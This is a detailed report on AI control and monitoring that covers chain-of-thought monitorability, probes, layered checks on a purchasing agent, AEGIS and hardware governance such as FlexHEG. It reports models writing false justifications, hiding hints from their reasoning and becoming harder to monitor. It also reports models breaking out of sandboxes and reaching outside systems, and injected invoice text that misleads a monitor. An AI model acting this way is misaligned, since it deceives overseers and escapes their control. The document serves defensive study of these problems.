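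Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to improve the reasoning without training against a monitor. An extra round of training rewards reasoning *C* that is informative about the model's own output *Y*, in the sense of mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and *H*(*Y*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The method needs no examples of bad behaviour. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning other researchers could no longer monitor well, because of compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on artificial documents. Monitoring improved for all three.

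However, reasoning can predict the output perfectly and still leave out a fact the monitor needs. If an agent's reasoning includes "I will mention the $9 offer", the monitor can predict what the agent will write but can't tell from that sentence whether anyone made the offer.

### When the evidence comes from the model

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning depends on text the agent wrote. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

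Reasoning of that kind can make a monitor worse. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't include the number of records compared or explain why the monitor did worse, so the exact figures deserve caution. The institute warned that models of one family may have the same blind spots. It couldn't try other companies' models on the full reasoning because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models, which the institute said made the evaluation less effective.

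More often, studies have found that the reasoning helps. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader evaluation from OpenAI, monitors in practical settings did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Whether the reasoning helps therefore depends on the models and the task. A developer who is unsure can run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and act if either run raises an alarm. In the institute's test, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but it would have used more computing and probably raised more false alarms.

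For Rule C, the manufacturer can use the quotes in the purchasing database as evidence, because the agent didn't write them. If the agent's reasoning mentions an offer of $9 that "came in by phone", a monitor with access to the database can at least see that it contains no record of the offer.

### Probes after retraining

A linear probe measures how far a model's activations point in one particular direction, set by the probe's weights *w*. Because the probe reads activations, a plausible sentence in the model's output can't mislead it. But *w* stays fixed when retraining changes the activations.

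Suppose a deceptive message used to produce activations of length 2 pointing exactly along *w*, where *w* has length 1. The probe's score is 2, and the alarm goes off at 1.5. Retraining then turns the direction in which the model represents deception by 45 degrees. The new score is:

$$2 \times \cos 45^\circ \approx 1.41$$

The probe raises no alarm. The model may behave just as before, because the same training also adjusted the later layers that use this signal, but the probe stayed the same.

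How far the directions move depends on the retraining. In experiments by Guo's group, fine-tuning made Llama comply with harmful requests but left its internal signal for refusing largely in place, so some probes may still work after a short round of fine-tuning. The developer can check whether a probe still works by running it on a fixed set of labelled messages after every change to the model.

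A check on live traffic can reveal the same problem. OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring and sends a stronger reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If a probe has stopped working and the reviewer flags every violation it receives, the reviewer has a 95% chance of catching at least one violation by the time the probe has missed about 59. A service with millions of users might reach that number quickly, but the purchasing agent might take years, so the fixed test set would suit the manufacturer better. For its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI skips the probes and sends the activity straight to the reviewer.

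### A monitor weaker than the model

Developers can avoid some shared errors by choosing a smaller or older model as the monitor, but that model may not understand the work it has to judge. Kim and colleagues showed how this distorts evaluation by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted their mistakes whenever it made the same ones. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong, so a judge that gets 70% of the answers right would give a perfect model a score of 70%.

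In the purchasing department, the agent might justify a counter-offer with a calculation about exchange rates and delivery risk. A monitor that can't follow the calculation could block a sound argument or accept a false one. The same monitor could still catch an invented supplier's quote, because looking up a quote is much easier than negotiating. The gap in ability between the monitor and the agent matters most when the monitor has to redo the agent's reasoning to judge it.

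A weaker monitor can still be the better choice. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of lies and the manufacturer is choosing a second. A strong candidate also misses 10%, and its errors correlate with the first monitor's at 0.6. A weaker one misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1:

$$\text{strong: } 0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 6.4\% \qquad \text{weak: } 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.12 = 3.2\%$$

The weaker monitor halves the number of lies that get past both. These numbers are invented, but Goel and colleagues offer some evidence that small models can have knowledge that larger ones lack. They trained small models on particular language tasks, then used those models' answers to train larger ones. The larger models improved most on tasks where the small and large models had made different mistakes. Some questions that the small model had answered correctly were still answered wrongly by a larger model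 trained on the true answers. The larger models trained on the small models' answers got 42% of these questions right.

### GPT-6 Astra and the trend in monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding was good news for monitoring because a model that can't easily shape its reasoning has difficulty keeping things out of it. Six months later, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

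The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is harder still to monitor through its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. So Astra appears to misbehave less than Sol, but its written reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

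OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control. The ability to work without written reasoning improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

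$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, and they can work out more in their activations before they write anything. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't prevent this, because ordinary improvement in the models is enough to cause it.

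In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with perplexity as one of the common measures. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but the result depends on the test text and on how each model splits it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. They would also have to test their monitors on real violations, since two models with the same perplexity may differ in how much a monitor can learn from their reasoning.

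## How do the mechanisms combine, and who can change the rules?

Suppose the purchasing agent has read a customer's file and now wants to pay a haulage firm $12,000 for moving that customer's goods. The bank passes the payment's reference text on to the firm, so the request is also a message, and Rules A and B both apply. A combined design handles it in four steps:

1. **The agent proposes the payment.** It sends the account, invoice number, amount, reference text and a signed human approval.
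2. **A monitoring model judges the meaning.** It compares the request with the order, the invoice and the delivery records, then allows or refuses it.
3. **A verified policy engine checks the rules.** It verifies the signature for Rule A and looks for the firm on the list of approved addresses for Rule B.
4. **A payment program carries it out.** This program shares a TEE with the policy engine and holds the only key the bank accepts. It signs the payment order and adds an entry to a signed record.

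### Removing one component at a time

Without the monitor, the agent can pay for a delivery that never took place. A busy employee may have signed the approval without checking, and the firm may be on the approved list. The engine has no rule about whether the goods arrived.

Without the policy engine, only the monitor checks payments, and an invoice that includes the words "already approved by finance" may cause it to approve an unsigned $12,000 payment. If the manufacturer keeps the engine but skips the proof, the engine will probably stop most forbidden payments, but a malformed invoice number could trigger a bug that lets one through.

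Without the TEE, the hosting company can copy the bank key and pay itself without sending a request to the monitor or the engine. The agent could also make payments this way if the manufacturer gave it a copy of the key.

Without the record, every check still works, but staff can't find out later which approvals the program accepted or notice that two suppliers share an owner. To make tampering visible, the program can include the previous hash in each new one:

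$$h_i = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{i-1},\ \text{entry}_i)$$

Altering entry 40 changes *h*<sub>40</sub> and every later hash. The host could still cut off the newest entries, so the program should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the hosting company.

The components also have to check the same request. Otherwise the agent could show the monitor a genuine haulage invoice and send the engine a different account number. To prevent this, the monitor can sign its verdict together with a hash of the request. The payment program then recomputes the hash and checks that it matches before paying.

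### Why the monitor can refuse but not override

Let *E*(*a*) mean that the engine allows request *a*, and *M*(*a*) that the monitor allows it. The payment program should pay only if both do:

$$\mathrm{Pay}(a)\ \Rightarrow\ E(a) \wedge M(a)$$

The proof about the engine covers every request for which *E*(*a*) is true. The monitor can only remove requests from that set, so the proof still holds even if the monitor is wrong, manipulated or badly trained.

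If the monitor could override the engine, a payment would need approval from only one of them. Suppose the engine blocks 1,000 forbidden payments and the monitor wrongly approves 2% of them. Twenty forbidden payments would then go out, compared with none if both had to approve. The real number could be much higher, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the monitor approves it.

The manufacturer can give a second employee a signing key, so that someone can approve urgent payments under Rule A when the usual signer is on holiday. An override for urgent payments could help fraudsters, who also claim that their payments are urgent.

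The joint rule stops more legitimate payments. If the engine wrongly blocks 3% of them and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, about 4% fail, which adds to the verifier tax. An employee may reasonably override the monitor's refusal, as long as the engine still has to allow the payment and the record includes the employee's decision. Someone who takes over the monitor can also stop all payments, but the manufacturer would notice that quickly.

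### Binding the rules to a particular job

A policy engine also needs a way to identify each agent and its job, which many companies lack. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the purchasing agent and a marketing agent share a key, the engine can't apply different rules to them.

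A separate credential solves only part of this problem, because it identifies the agent without showing what the agent will do next. Agents also hand work to other agents, and Otsuka and colleagues require each handover to narrow the permitted actions. If the purchasing agent asks a helper to sort invoices, the helper may read invoices but can't gain the right to pay them. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of handovers.

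*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that ties an agent's permitted behaviour to the individual job. It is designed for high-performance computing centres, where many researchers share machines and storage. AEGIS is meant to stop an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions an attacker has planted in a data file. Centres normally allow an agent's encrypted connection to its language model, so such an agent can leak data through it.

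Before the job starts, AEGIS creates a constraint profile. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, limits its running time and data volume, and restricts what it may share with other agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and links it to the job's number in Slurm, the software that assigns jobs to machines, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile.

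While the job runs, a small program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts other programs. Once a second, AEGIS sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with each other, and AEGIS reports a possible hidden channel if one agent writes a file and another soon reads it.

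### How AEGIS performed

Li and colleagues ran four attacks on a 256-core server, three times each. One hid instructions in shared research files, one left them in a temporary folder, one used a compromised tool, and one had two agents cooperate. AEGIS detected the attack in all 12 runs, typically after half a second. The delay was that long because the attacks began midway between two checks. With checks every ten seconds, detection took five seconds.

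Between 50 and 519 bytes typically escaped before detection, and 50 bytes are enough for three 16-digit card numbers. An agent that tried to send as much as possible in half a second could leak far more. Li and colleagues accept that AEGIS contains an attack without preventing its first step. AEGIS could usefully watch what the purchasing agent reads, but it can't replace a payment program that checks each request before paying.

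In a separate, scripted version of the tests, the group switched off four specialised checks one at a time, and exactly one attack got through each time. This supports using several kinds of check. But the group had matched each check to one of its own attacks, so the result doesn't show how AEGIS would handle a fifth kind of attack.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were independent, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In stress tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer. In scripted tests of mixed ordinary work, the total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4% with 500.

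AEGIS doesn't use a TEE, despite the paper's title. Ordinary software produces its signed summaries, so the verifier has to trust the kernel of the machine it is checking. An administrator who controls that kernel could forge the summaries. The quality of the profile also depends on who writes it, and Li and colleagues recommend human review when the stakes are high.

### Who may sign an update?

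All of these protections depend on who can change them. The manufacturer will need to update its policy, its monitor and its keys, and a harmful update looks different in each case:

| What changes | Possible harmful update | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The limit rises from $10,000 to $10 million | The changed line and the new proof |
| Monitoring model | The new weights ignore invented offers | Results on a fixed set of test messages |
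| Keys | An attacker's key replaces the one for checking approvals | Who holds the matching private key |

The keys need the most protection. Someone who replaces the approval key can sign their own payments without changing Rule A. The monitor is the hardest to review, because nobody can read a model's weights and tell what it will overlook.

The simplest arrangement is to let the operator approve updates. Here the manufacturer should have that role, because the hosting company has no reason to protect the manufacturer's money. A single update key allows quick repairs, but a dishonest employee who holds it could raise the limit, make a payment and restore the limit a minute later. The manufacturer could also weaken the monitor just before a negotiation, so this arrangement gives suppliers no protection under Rule C.

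With a public log, the manufacturer has to publish a hash of every release, and suppliers accept messages only from listed versions. The fellow at MIRI points out that this makes it harder to give one victim a special version with a back door, because everyone can see that the version exists. If outsiders can't reproduce the build to check the hash, they can rely on a build service such as GitHub Actions to certify it, but then they also have to trust that service. A log doesn't stop a bad release, and it helps only if someone reads it. If the release is a new version of a monitor, the log shows that the weights changed but not whether the change matters.

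Approval by several parties can stop a bad release before anyone installs it. Suppose *n* people hold keys and an update needs *k* signatures. If an attacker controls each key with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance of a harmful update is:

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, c^i (1-c)^{n-i}$$

Take *c* = 5%, and suppose each keyholder is unreachable 10% of the time when an urgent repair is needed. These are invented numbers, but they show the trade-off:

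| Signatures needed | Attacker can push an update | Urgent repair has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring everyone's signature is very safe against attackers but makes repairs slow. Requiring three of five signatures does better than two of three on both counts. The advantage shrinks if all the keyholders work for the same boss or keep their keys on the same kind of vulnerable device. For Rule C, a suppliers' association could hold one of the keys.

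The manufacturer can also make it easier to tighten the rules than to loosen them. For example, one keyholder might be able to suspend payments, while raising the limit requires three. This follows the same principle as letting the monitor refuse but not override. Not every change is clearly a tightening or a loosening, because a new version of the program may fix one bug and introduce another.

### A leased model with an off-switch

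These arrangements work for payments because the bank accepts only one key. A company that lends out its AI model has no equivalent way to enforce its conditions, since the borrower can copy the weights and run them without any safeguards. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a joint project on this problem by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, and the company Mithril Security.

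Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how the prototype, AIGovTool, works. The borrower runs an Intel SGX enclave, and the model's owner, called the custodian, sends the model to the enclave only after checking the enclave's attestation report. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has queries left. If the server denies the request or is switched off, the model stops answering.

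The demonstration used COVIDNet, a medical model far smaller than today's language models. It showed that a custodian can limit the use of a model on someone else's machine, but only by capping the number of queries. A borrower with 1,000 queries left can ask 1,000 harmful ones unless the enclave also contains a monitor. The borrower also has physical access to the machine, and researchers with such access have extracted keys from TEEs. The custodian alone decides when to switch the model off, so a hospital that relied on the model would lose access if the custodian went bankrupt or its server failed.

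### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by ARIA, proposes building the checks into AI chips and sharing control over them. A FlexHEG device puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

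An ordinary TEE can produce a trustworthy record of what it ran, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that a TEE can't stop the owner from running other software on the same hardware. A guarantee processor could prevent this, for example by blocking training beyond a certain amount of computing unless the developer runs safety tests, or by allowing a model to run only on approved devices with its monitor attached.

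The chip's owner, a government or a group of states could have the authority to set the rules. The device would accept an update only if enough parties named in advance had signed it, and different kinds of update could require different signatures. Petrie and Aarne also allow for updates that change who must approve later ones. Such an update should need at least as many signatures as any other. Otherwise someone could lower the requirement from six signatures to one and then approve any update alone.

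The main argument for FlexHEG is that rival states could make promises about AI that the other side can check. A state could prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or the model itself. The guarantee processors would add up the computation done by thousands of chips and sign only a statement that the total was below the limit.

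Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to ask when states would keep such an agreement. It suggests that an agreement can last if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory isn't worth much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, these figures are almost exactly the break-even point:

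$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

The agreement is worth 1, so breaking it gains almost nothing. But if a government thinks victory is worth twice as much as the balance of power, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 to that government, which gives it a reason to cheat. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on leaders' beliefs, which chips can't control.

### Misuse and privacy

A government can also use a device that enforces a treaty to impose its own wishes. In August 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA objected to kill switches and built-in back doors because they create single points of failure. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but the technical objection is sound, because a stolen master key could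 disable a country's data centres.

FlexHEG's designers try to avoid this by publishing the design, requiring several signatures and making sure that nobody can trigger the self-destruct mechanism remotely. They also consider using guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision. Even so, the proposal's update requirement could serve as a kill switch. To keep devices up to date, the guarantee processor might block the AI chip if it doesn't receive an update every three months. If nine states control the updates and six must sign, any four can shut down every chip by withholding their signatures. A set of permanently allowed workloads, which Petrie and colleagues include in their list of possible rules, is one partial remedy.

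A complete shutdown is also a crude response. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that many threats don't require one and that it would disrupt other work on the same system. The paper proposes hardware that can slow AI down by varying amounts. Misusing this hardware would do less damage than misusing a shutdown, but someone would still have to decide when to slow a chip and by how much.

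A guarantee processor that can inspect everything on a chip could become a tool for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system of control would have significant potential for abuse, but reply that devices configured only to verify claims would give states no new power to coerce anyone. The fellow at MIRI makes a stronger case for privacy, arguing that an auditor can confirm that every conversation passes through a monitor without reading any of them, and that flagged conversations can go to a second protected system. People would still have to trust whoever writes the monitor's rules, because a monitor trained to report political dissent would pass the same technical checks.

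FlexHEG would not catch some kinds of misuse. A model that searches for security holes performs much the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. As with Rule C, whether the search is misuse depends on facts outside the machine.

### Readiness

FlexHEG's designers wanted devices ready for large data centres by 2027. By Petrie and Aarne's own estimate, the most secure version, in which chip makers build the guarantee processor into new chips, could not meet that date. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the whole change would have taken 3.7 to 7.9 years, finishing between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

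Adding the checks to existing machines would be faster. A data centre could replace its network cards with ones that contain a guarantee processor, because large training runs have to send data through them. A firmware update would be faster still, but an attacker with physical access may be able to make the chip accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its voltage at the right moment. The chip would also be difficult to enclose securely. When the report appeared, only four devices on sale had the highest American rating for physical tamper protection, all small security processors, and an enclosure for an AI chip must let out far more heat than theirs.

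Because older chips would remain in use during the transition, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that a significant share of the world's computing power would stay outside such a system for years. This makes the problem of unaccounted machines worse. The paper argues that the system only has to make evasion more expensive than it is now. That is a reasonable standard for export controls, but a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe has to detect even a single violator who can afford to evade it.

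*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats development time as a central unsolved problem. It describes a design for an off-switch made of thousands of small blocks spread across a chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of these blocks, but manufacturers would need to redesign the chip to include them.

### Safety cases before training

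Developers already need to contain models during training and testing. Complete mediation has failed in tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal tests, and Anthropic disclosed the same year that its models had reached outside systems from test environments.

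On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants the argument earlier, because a model can do damage before deployment. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

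Such a case for containment would have to list every route out of the training environment and give evidence that each is closed. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend attacking the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model can reach, including stored copies of web pages. The attacks should use versions of the model saved during training, because a sandbox that contained an earlier model may not contain a more capable one. Even if 3,000 independent attempts failed, the success rate could still be one in a thousand, so a developer also needs an argument from the design, for example that the machines have no internet connection.

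For monitoring, the case would have to show what share of harmful actions the monitor catches and whether it can stop a run in time. The guidelines call for live monitoring that misses very little, alerts to a person on call and an automatic pause before harm occurs. They also recommend keeping records of the agents' activity in storage that nobody can rewrite. Safeguards can fail together, and a monitor that catches 95% of ordinary violations may catch none that use an unknown flaw, so the developer would need to test whether the monitor detects the escapes that the sandbox fails to stop.

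OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models. Its strongest models regularly try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from.

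OpenAI still controls the decisions itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both groups belong to the same organisation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, though perhaps not enough. The same post reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could provide an outside opinion, but it could prevent an unsafe training run only if the developer needed its approval to continue.
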